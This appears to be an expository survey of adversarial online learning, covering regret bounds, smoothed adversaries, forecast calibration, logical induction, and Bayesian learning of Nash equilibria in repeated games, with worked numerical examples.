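When the evader may give any labels, even the best rule errs. If the class has dimension d, the evader can use a shattered tree of depth d. It shows the point at the top of the tree T/d times, choosing each label by a coin flip, then follows the branch for the more common label and repeats the process with the next point. Every learner makes T/2 errors on average. But some rule in the class gives each of the d points its more common label, and at each point it makes on average about 0.4√(T/d) fewer errors than the learner. Over all d points, the learner's expected regret is therefore about 0.4√(dT). The rules "always 0" and "always 1" form a class of dimension 1, which gives the 0.4√T of Cover's game.

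For the upper bound, Ben-David and colleagues replace the infinite class with a finite list of predictors. Littlestone's optimal learner errs at most d times on the labels given by any rule in the class, so running the learner and overruling it in those rounds reproduces the rule's labels. The list has one predictor for each choice of at most d rounds to overrule, about Tᵈ in total. Exponential weights over this list have regret of at most √(½dT ln T).

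That left the upper and lower bounds a factor of √(ln T) apart. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) closed the gap in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* by proving that the best possible regret is of order √(dT). For thresholds on 1,000 grid points, with 10,000 rounds and d = 9, the coin-flipping evader forces a regret of about 120 errors, and exponential weights over the 1,000 rules guarantee a regret of at most 186.

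Alon and colleagues reach this result by asking how large a random sample must be to stay representative when it can influence later data. A navigation app, for example, estimates traffic from a sample of drivers and then changes the traffic by rerouting them. Alon and colleagues show that, for a class of sets of dimension d, a random sample of order d/ε² items is enough, with high probability, to estimate the share of items in every set to within ε. This holds even if an opponent picks each item after seeing which earlier ones were sampled. If d is infinite, no sample size is enough in general.

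### Limiting the adversary

The evader that halves the interval has to place its points ever more precisely, to within about 10⁻¹⁵ by round 50. Even so, as Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) observe in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, people often read an infinite Littlestone dimension as an impossibility result, because linear thresholds and neural networks both have one.

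*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) limits this precision by requiring the evader to give the same label to every point within a distance τ of the one it shows. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the evader can then force at most log₂(1/τ) − 1 errors, rounded down, however long the game lasts. With τ = 0.001, that is 8 errors.

We could also make the evader announce all its points, in order, before the game, but let it choose the labels later. A threshold can label 10,000 points in only 10,001 ways, so a learner that follows the majority of the labellings still possible makes at most 13 errors. The evader can force all 13 by listing the midpoint first, then the two quarter points, and so on. For a class of finite dimension d, *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) shows that such an evader can still force on the order of log d errors. Daga and Ramu report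 that Chase and colleagues have since raised this to √d. If the learner chooses the order of the points, it makes only 2 errors in finding an interval on a grid of any size.

Smoothed analysis requires the adversary's points to be slightly random. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice although it takes exponential time in the worst case. In each round, a σ-smooth adversary picks a probability distribution, and the point is drawn at random from it. The distribution may give no region more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. With σ = 1, the points are uniform. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can put all the probability on an interval of length 0.01 but not on a shorter one. It can still choose the labels freely and react to everything the learner has done.

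*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), by the same three authors, shows that the VC dimension then determines the regret. The main step is to treat the adversary's points as part of a larger set of uniform points. If σ = 0.01, the adversary's probability density never exceeds 100. We can draw uniform points one at a time and keep each with a probability equal to the adversary's density at that point divided by 100. The first point we keep has exactly the adversary's distribution. We keep one draw in a hundred on average, so the chance of keeping none in 1,600 draws is about one in ten million. With 1,600 draws in each of 10,000 rounds, the adversary's points almost certainly all lie among the 16 million uniform points.

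A learner can now use a list of a million thresholds, spaced one millionth apart. Any other threshold disagrees with its neighbour on the list only on points in the gap between two listed thresholds. The 16 million uniform points put about 16 in each gap on average and about 40 in the fullest gap, so the best possible threshold makes at most about 40 fewer errors than the best one on the list. Adding this to 263, the regret bound for exponential weights with a million rules, gives a total regret bound of about 300, compared with 5,000 when the adversary can place its points exactly.

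For a class of VC dimension d, the general bound is of order

√(T d ln(1/σ)) + d ln(T/σ),

up to logarithmic factors, and Haghtalab and colleagues prove a lower bound that nearly matches it. Since σ appears only inside a logarithm, even a little randomness in the points helps a great deal.

The list of thresholds works because we know the points are close to uniform. In general, smoothness is relative to some base distribution, which the learner may not know. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives an efficient method that works without knowing the base distribution, σ or the length of the game. It uses Hannan's method of adding random noise to the past record, and its regret is of order d√(T/σ), which is optimal up to a factor of √d. Not knowing the base distribution substantially increases the regret bound, because 1/σ takes the place of ln(1/σ).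 With σ = 0.01, 1/σ is 100 and ln(1/σ) is about 4.6.

*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) identifies the families of distributions under which every class of finite VC dimension is learnable. These families must satisfy a looser form of smoothness, which bounds a region's probability in terms of its probability under the base distribution, but not necessarily in proportion to it. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) studies probability forecasts under logarithmic loss. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) relaxes the benchmark instead of restricting the adversary, and also obtains regret bounds based on the VC dimension.

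*Prediction against a limited adversary* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2020) studies a forecaster who chooses which expert to follow. Each expert is right with a fixed probability, but the adversary may overwrite one expert's result in each round. If the adversary can make all the experts equally good on average, the forecaster has no reason to prefer any of them. By the paper's criterion, the adversary can do this with two experts who are right 80% and 20% of the time, but not with five of each kind, because one change per round is too few.

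### Probability forecasts and calibration

A forecaster who announces probabilities faces a different test, called calibration. Of the days with a 30% forecast of rain, about 30% should be rainy. For each probability p the forecaster has used, we take the absolute difference between the number of 1s in the rounds with that forecast and the number that p implies. The calibration error is the sum of these differences. If a forecaster announces 0.7 on 100 days and 60 of them are rainy, this adds 10 to the error. The forecasts are calibrated in the long run if the error grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

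Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, credit Oakes and Dawid with proving in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster achieves this on every sequence. Nature uses the diagonal construction, emitting 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Every forecast below one half is then too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. Rounds with the same forecast all err in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel, and the calibration error after T rounds is at least T/2.

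Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can stay calibrated on every sequence. Suppose the forecaster flips a coin in each round to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. Nature could defeat this forecaster by emitting 1 after 0.49 and 0 after 0.51, but it must choose each outcome before it sees the forecast, so the proportion of 1s is about the same after either forecast. If that proportion is one half, each forecast is off by 0.01. If it is higher or lower, the forecaster can move to a different pair of neighbouring values. If nature could see each forecast before choosing the outcome, the error would again be at least T/2.

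Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, outlines a later proof by Hart. If the forecaster knew the probability that nature would emit a 1 next, it could announce that probability, rounded to a grid. The minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that some randomised forecaster does equally well without knowing the probability. This argument proves that the forecaster exists but gives no efficient way to compute its forecasts.

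### How small the calibration error can be

The classical rate of T^(2/3) comes from the choice of grid. With m grid values, each forecast occurs in about T/m rounds, and chance produces a deviation of about √(T/m) for each value, which adds up to m√(T/m) = √(mT). Rounding adds an error of up to about T/m. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance, and the two are equal when m = T^(1/3), where each is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means 100 grid values and an error of about 10,000 from each source, or 1% of the rounds.

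For two decades, the only known lower bound was √T, which comes from fair coin flips. Qiao and Valiant, in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020), raised it to T^0.528 with two techniques. The first, early stopping, lets nature preserve a large error whenever one occurs, before the forecaster can repair it. The second, sidestepping, makes repairs difficult. Suppose the forecaster has announced 0.6 in 100 rounds and seen 70 1s, ten too many. If nature now emits 1s with probability 0.5, the forecaster can reduce the surplus by continuing to announce 0.6, but if nature emits them with probability 0.7, announcing 0.6 makes the surplus larger.

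*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) studies this contest as a board game on a row of n cells. One player, in nature's role, points to an empty cell. The other may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and must then put a plus or a minus in it. A plus represents an error of too many 1s that the forecaster hasn't repaired, and a minus represents one of too few. If the second player can always keep the number of signs left after n moves below n^β for some β < 1, a forecaster can beat T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues found such a strategy but didn't calculate how much it lowers the exponent. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an oblivious adversary.

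*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the best explicit upper bound, T^0.662942288. If we ignore constant factors, the upper bound on the error after a million rounds is about 9,500, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3), and the lower bound is about 1,800. Zhang gives a forecaster that beats T^(2/3) in polynomial time, but its number of steps grows as T^(7/2) log T, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 10,000 rounds.

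The impossibility result for deterministic forecasters depends on treating 0.49 and 0.51 as unrelated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster alternates between them for 10,000 rounds, and the outcome is 1 after every 0.49 and 0 after every 0.51. The calibration error is 5,100. But changing every forecast to 0.5 would make them perfectly calibrated, with a total change of only 100. The smallest total change that achieves perfect calibration is called the calibration distance. Ji and Gu report that in 2025 Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a deterministic forecaster that keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T rounds, or 201 for 10,000 rounds.

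Ji and Gu prove that no forecaster can do better than order √T for this distance, improving the previous lower bound of T^(1/3). Fair coin flips don't give √T, because the forecaster can cancel past deviations by shifting its forecasts slightly. Ji and Gu's adversary counters this by raising the probability of a 1 whenever there have been more 1s than the forecasts implied, and lowering it when there have been fewer. If the surplus or shortfall reaches √T/3, the adversary emits the same bit for the rest of the game, so the forecaster can never reduce it.

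### Passing the test without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra's forecaster uses only past forecasts and outcomes, without any meteorology. It would still pass the calibration test in any climate, so passing the test is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second half. A forecaster who announces 100% throughout the first half and 0% throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who announces 50% every day. But the average squared error is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

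A forecaster can aim for both calibration and accuracy by starting from an existing predictor and correcting its probabilities as outcomes arrive. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) studies how to reduce the calibration error per round to ε while raising the predictor's squared error by at most ε². This takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, or about a million for ε = 0.01, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Calibration alone takes fewer rounds when ε is small, because the total calibration error over T rounds can grow more slowly than T^(2/3).

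## The view that a learner need only resist cheap exploitation

An opponent that can compute a deterministic learner's predictions can contradict every one of them, but computing them takes time. Some researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents that reason and choose, therefore judge a learner only by how it fares against opponents that use less computation than it does. The learner may make errors, and it may lose to an opponent with more computing power, but these weaker opponents should not be able to profit from its errors without limit.

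The case starts from a problem with probability theory. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and under the laws of probability a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Anyone who obeys those laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

A traditional defence of those laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) objects that this standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe. The paper keeps the betting test but allows only bookmakers whose strategies an efficient program could produce.

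### Prices, traders and exploitation

In their set-up, a program gives every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%. A slow prover also publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

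A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far. This function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in the order.

We value shares in unsettled sentences by considering every way of labeling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each labeling gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

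Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents together cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

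Many properties follow from the absence of such traders. Every price must converge, because if one kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if its proof would take a million times longer to appear. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy shares for less than 90 cents, wait for the proofs and make at least 10 cents on each share. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

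### A sentence about its own price

Gödel's diagonal lemma, used to prove his incompleteness theorem, lets us write a sentence that refers to its own price. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price that day is below 80 cents. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and the share is too cheap, while at 90 cents the sentence is false and the share is too expensive.

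Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents. Suppose instead that it was below 75 cents on infinitely many days. The sentences for those days are all true. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the prover had worked out that day's price and confirmed the sentence, collect $1, and then buy again. It would gain at least 25 cents each time and never have more than 75 cents at risk. If the price was above 85 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could sell one share at a time and keep at least 85 cents. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so the price can stay away from 80 cents on only finitely many days. (To make these strategies continuous, the trader can reduce its order gradually as the price approaches 80 cents.)

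A trader that bought whenever the price was below 80 cents and sold otherwise would win every day, gaining about 20 cents when the sentence was true and about 80 cents when it was false. The rules exclude this trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents. A continuous strategy that buys just below 80 cents and sells just above must trade very little in between, and the market's price ends up in that narrow range.

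If we replace 80 cents with 50, the truth values of χ₁, χ₂, … form a diagonal sequence. A predictor that guesses "true" when the price is 50 cents or more, and "false" otherwise, is wrong every day. Nature used the same rule to defeat every deterministic forecaster in the calibration game. The market doesn't escape this, since its squared error on these sentences tends to 0.25 a day, the same as always announcing one half. But it does avoid being confidently wrong. The continuity rule makes traders treat nearby prices similarly, much as calibration distance treats nearby forecasts similarly.

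### Building the market

The market must avoid being exploited by any of infinitely many traders, so Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one. They list all efficient traders and, for each trader k and each whole number b, make a version that stops trading before it can lose more than b dollars. The combined trader copies every version's orders, scaled down by a factor of 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. It can lose at most $2, and if any efficient trader exploits the market, so does the combined one.

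Each day, the market uses the combined trader's strategy to set prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. With only one sentence to price, the market sets the price at $1 if the combined trader would still buy there, because no share is worth more, and at $0 if it would still sell there. Otherwise, the trader's order changes continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, so at some price it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once. Like Hibbard's simulating predictor, the market wins because it has enough computing power to run all its opponents.

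### When feedback takes ever longer to arrive

The traders who bet on χₙ waited for one bet to pay out before making the next. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) show in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* why a learner may need to wait in a similar way. They consider a learner that predicts the results of ever larger computations. By the time it learns one result, it has made many more predictions, and the delays keep growing.

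In their main example, the learner predicts a series of fair coin flips. It predicts the first flip once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and it learns how a coin landed only after making all its predictions about that flip. The best forecast is always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A "gambler" always forecasts heads with certainty, so its error is 0 or 1.

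After six coins, the learner has made 111,111 predictions, 100,000 of them about the sixth coin. If that coin lands heads, the gambler who always forecasts heads has a total loss of at most 11,111. The best possible forecaster, which always forecasts 0.5, has lost about 27,778, so its regret is at least 15% of the number of rounds. If the coin lands tails, the same is true relative to the gambler who always forecasts tails. With both gamblers in the reference class, no learner's average regret tends to zero, because the latest coin always outweighs all the earlier ones. Giving later predictions less weight would solve the problem for these coins, but not if the learner had to predict the kth coin 10 to the power 10ᵏ times.

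Their algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters on only some of their predictions. For each pair, it picks a prediction on which the two disagree and waits for the result before picking another. It then follows the forecaster whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad, after small corrections for each forecaster's place on the list. In the example, each coin now counts only once, however many predictions it affected. The forecaster that predicts 0.5 loses 0.25 per coin and each gambler loses 0.5 on average, so the gamblers fall behind.

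The theorem covers any countable list of forecasters. If one of them makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence, given the information available, and every outcome there is eventually revealed, then EvOp's loss on that subsequence converges to that forecaster's. But convergence can be extremely slow. The best forecaster needs 20 coins to build up an expected lead of 5 over a gambler, and by then the learner has made about 10¹⁹ predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues don't show that EvOp matches the best forecaster on the list when none is optimal. The theorem also assumes that a fixed random process generates the outcomes regardless of the learner's forecasts, so it gives no protection from an evader.

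### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Prices alone don't tell an agent what to do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar test to choices. In each round, an agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

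- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its rewards on these tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses which option the agent takes, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

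Suppose the environment can predict the agent. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and 0 if it chooses B. No agent can know both rewards in advance and always choose the larger one, because B's reward would be larger if it chose A, and A's would be larger if it chose B.

The auction doesn't require information about the reward B would have given. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 recommends A and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends B and promises 0.9. Hypothesis 1 always earns back what it bids. Hypothesis 2 pays at least 0.5 whenever it outbids hypothesis 1, and gets nothing back. In one version of the auction, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n, which gives hypothesis 2 about 3.6 over a million rounds. Both accounts are empty in the first round, and after that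 hypothesis 2 can afford to win at most seven times. The agent therefore takes A in almost every round and averages nearly 0.5.

More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option that gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least L. The same holds for an option whose rewards are random with an average of L, and for one whose rewards only look random to the agent. For example, if the agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, it learns to take the 0.6, provided it can't predict the digits.

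In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, this guarantee gives no protection against an evader that can compute the agent's choices, because neither bit has a guaranteed reward above 0. The agent can lose every round, lower its estimate to 0 and still meet both conditions, since every hypothesis that predicts a higher reward fails its tests. If the game also offers a private coin flip as a third option, the agent learns to average at least 0.5.

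Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most artificial agents could randomise in practice, but they don't think rationality should depend on being able to. They also object to minimising regret when the environment predicts the agent. In their example, an agent chooses between two options and takes the first with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option receives 3/4, and its regret is 1/4 because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but receives only 1/4. Regret here compares the two options while holding the environment's prediction fixed, even though a different choice would have changed that prediction.

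When two such agents play each other, the theory permits a wide range of outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 0.7 from mutual cooperation and 0.3 from mutual defection. Two agents can cooperate in nearly every round and still meet both conditions. A hypothesis that recommends defecting may predict a reward of 0.9, but if each agent tests it only in rounds when the other also defects, the reward is 0.3 every time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that play can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee by always making the same choice. They consider this an advantage of the theory, since regret minimisers end up defecting. But their proof coordinates the two agents' tests, and it doesn't show that agents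 built separately would learn to cooperate.

### Slow learning, long running times and stronger opponents

A logical inductor may behave badly for any finite length of time. If we replaced its prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones, efficient traders could each make only a finite extra profit, so the market would still be a logical inductor. We therefore can't confirm from a finite record that a market meets the criterion. The bounds in the construction are also weak. The construction scales down the orders of trader number 20, which has a budget of $5, by a factor of about 34 million. That trader could make more than $60 million before the combined trader was sure to show a profit.

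Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a deadline after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a program, we could search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a margin and a day past the deadline on which the price was too low. One search would always succeed, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence never tends to $1. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. A defender can reply that the same argument applies to any computable method that becomes certain of all theorems and nothing else. The argument doesn't rule out useful deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, but the construction doesn't supply them.

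Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They note that we could allow only traders that run in, for example, quadratic time, which would make the market less capable but reduce the computation it needs. The auction needs less computation than the market, and can run in only slightly more time than the hypotheses it covers if it introduces new ones slowly enough. However, a good hypothesis far down the list is then not tested for a long time.

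An agent has to use more computation than the hypotheses it covers. If it didn't, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues use this diagonal argument to prove that the agent must lie outside the class of programs it covers.

The same asymmetry leaves a logical inductor exposed to stronger opponents. A trader with enough time to run the market's program could calculate the price of χₙ in advance. With the threshold at 50 cents, it could place a fixed order to buy if that price was below 50 cents and to sell otherwise. A fixed order is continuous, so the continuity rule would allow it, and the trader would gain about 50 cents on every settled bet. The defence of the criterion is that every deterministic computable learner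 has such an opponent, so the opponent's computing power has to be limited. That is reasonable when the learner has far more computing power than anyone betting against it. Otherwise, private randomness offers protection that the criterion does not provide.

A logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, but this alone is not hard to achieve. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs a limit-computable probability function over the sentences of arithmetic by extending the axioms until they settle every sentence, then giving each sentence a probability of 1 or 0. This function obeys the laws of probability, but it assigns 1 or 0 even to sentences that the original axioms leave open. A logical inductor gives those sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit, and it also has to recognise patterns among theorems before they are proved.

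*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as an answer to a problem with agents that act only on what they can prove about each other. Such an agent either finds a proof within its resource limit or doesn't, and has no degree of confidence in between. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the related problem of a predictor whose environment contains the predictor itself, and uses another fixed-point argument to show that suitable predictors exist.

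## Agents that must predict agents like themselves

A learner that only has to resist weaker opponents can rely on having more computing power. It has no such advantage against an equal, and each side has to predict an opponent that is trying to predict it.

Oskar Morgenstern described this problem in a 1935 article on foresight in economics, using a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, on his way to the Continent, and sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform as the train leaves. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off early, at Canterbury. This works in the story. But if Moriarty had foreseen it, he would have stopped at Canterbury too. Holmes should then have stayed on the train, in which case Moriarty should have gone to Dover after all. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end this chain of reasoning.

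In 1944 Oskar Morgenstern and John von Neumann treated Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes as a game. The table gives Moriarty's payoffs, and Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains. Moriarty does worst if Holmes escapes at Dover, because Holmes then reaches the Continent.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

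If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty gains 40 on average at either station. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, Holmes loses 40 on average at either station. Neither can gain by changing his own probabilities, so these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, in which Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time.

The calculation doesn't explain why either man would expect the other to use these probabilities. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues make the same point about rock, paper, scissors in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The equilibrium is to choose at random, but a player who has usually seen her opponent choose rock has good reason to choose paper. To justify the equilibrium, we need to show that players who start with other beliefs would learn to play it.

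### Beliefs with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved a result of this kind for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees everyone's past moves and cares less about later rounds. She starts with a probability distribution over her opponents' possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply to it. She doesn't need to assume that her opponents are rational or know their payoffs.

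A player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to the strategies her opponents use. If everyone's beliefs do, the players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Here "predict" means giving nearly the right probabilities to the next moves, which is weaker than naming them.

The result about prediction follows from the bound that makes Solomonoff induction work. If a player gives the opponent's true strategy a starting weight of 0.001, the expected total of her squared errors over the whole game is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the errors must approach zero. Each player then makes a best reply to nearly correct expectations.

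Those expectations may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Two players may cooperate forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each believes that the other would punish a defection. Because neither defects, neither finds out whether the other would have punished it. Their play looks the same as in an equilibrium in which both really would punish a defection.

A small class of strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the condition can hold. Each strategy cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy that defects only after the other player does. Suppose, as before, that mutual cooperation pays 0.7, mutual defection pays 0.3, and defecting against a cooperator pays 0.9. Against an opponent who will start defecting in round 10, a sufficiently patient player does best to start defecting in round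 9, and that strategy is also in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the best reply is in the class whatever weights the player gives its members. Two players who choose their best replies this way end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Kalai and Lehrer's proof assumes *absolute continuity*, a slightly weaker condition than a grain of truth. It means that a player gives positive probability to every event that can in fact happen. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, argue that this is a mild condition in games that end but a strong one in games that don't, because it then covers events that no one can observe in finite time. For example, suppose an opponent plays 1 with probability 0.3 in every round, and a player starts out thinking every probability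 between 0 and 1 equally likely. After 1,000 rounds her estimate will be close to 0.3, and it keeps improving. But she gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of 1s is exactly 0.3, which is certain to happen. So a player can learn to predict without satisfying absolute continuity.

Even when players satisfy absolute continuity, there is the objection that this condition assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to establish. The players have to agree from the start on what is possible, and the theory doesn't explain how they would come to agree. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of convergence and concluded, from the role absolute continuity plays in it, that the result may have little relevance.

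### Why the best reply falls outside the class

Adding a single strategy to the class can remove the grain of truth. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, suppose we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two players have been defecting for a while, and one of them thinks the other may be using either tit-for-tat or a strategy that never forgives. If she is patient, her best reply is to cooperate for two rounds, then go back to defecting if the other player hasn't cooperated. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, so an opponent whose beliefs cover only that class has ruled out the strategy she will use.

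The same thing happens in matching pennies. The predictor that beat all four one-state evaders had to remember which of them it had eliminated, so it needed more than one state. An evader that gives positive probability only to one-state predictors therefore excludes this predictor. We could enlarge the class to include it, but the best reply to the larger class would typically need even more memory. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

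Taking a very large class doesn't help either. There are uncountably many strategies, so no prior can give all of them positive probability. A mixture over only the computable ones isn't computable, and best replies to it may not be either.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are sufficiently diverse, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. He generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which he circulated in 2003 and published in 2005. Wyeth and colleagues summarise the two papers as showing that no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

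- Each player learns to predict any opponent in the class.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic strategy in the class that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

The theorem covers games where no action is always at least as good as the others, and where the most a player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff an opponent can force on her. In matching pennies, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a fixed action guarantees only 0, but an opponent can't force a player's payoff below one half.

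Matching pennies also shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose that the predictor's best reply is a deterministic strategy s in the class. An evader can run s on the same history and play the opposite bit. This is a simple change to s, so the evader is in the class too, and the predictor learns to predict it. The predictor should then win nearly every round by playing a best reply. But s loses every round against this evader, so it can't be a best reply. If the best reply randomises, the condition on deterministic strategies provides a deterministic strategy for the evader to contradict, and the predictor again loses too often.

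This is the diagonal construction again, except that the contradicting evader only has to be an opponent that the predictor considers possible. The predictor's beliefs can be inconsistent even if it never meets that evader.

One reply is that players don't need to be able to learn every strategy in a class. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that optimal play is learnable, and that this requirement can be met in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers. The examples include coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Two drivers who predict each other correctly both benefit, so neither has a reason to be unpredictable.

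Another reply is to give up strict Bayesian updating. *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity* considers players who start without a grain of truth but occasionally revise beliefs that have been performing badly. Play converges in probability to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, however small the probability of a revision. The players' original beliefs then matter less, but the theorem requires players to depart from the rationality that Kalai and Lehrer set out to study.

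### When payoffs are slightly uncertain

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) challenges a different part of the theory. In its games, players don't know each other's payoffs exactly. For example, everyone may know that the game is roughly matching pennies, but a random process adds a small amount to each payoff, and only the player who receives that payoff sees the amount.

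Suppose that the predictor gets a reward of 1 for matching a 0 and 1.02 for matching a 1. If it considers only the current round, it is indifferent between its two guesses only when it believes the evader will play 1 with probability exactly 1/2.02, or about 0.49505. With any other belief, one guess has a higher expected reward, and the predictor makes that guess with certainty.

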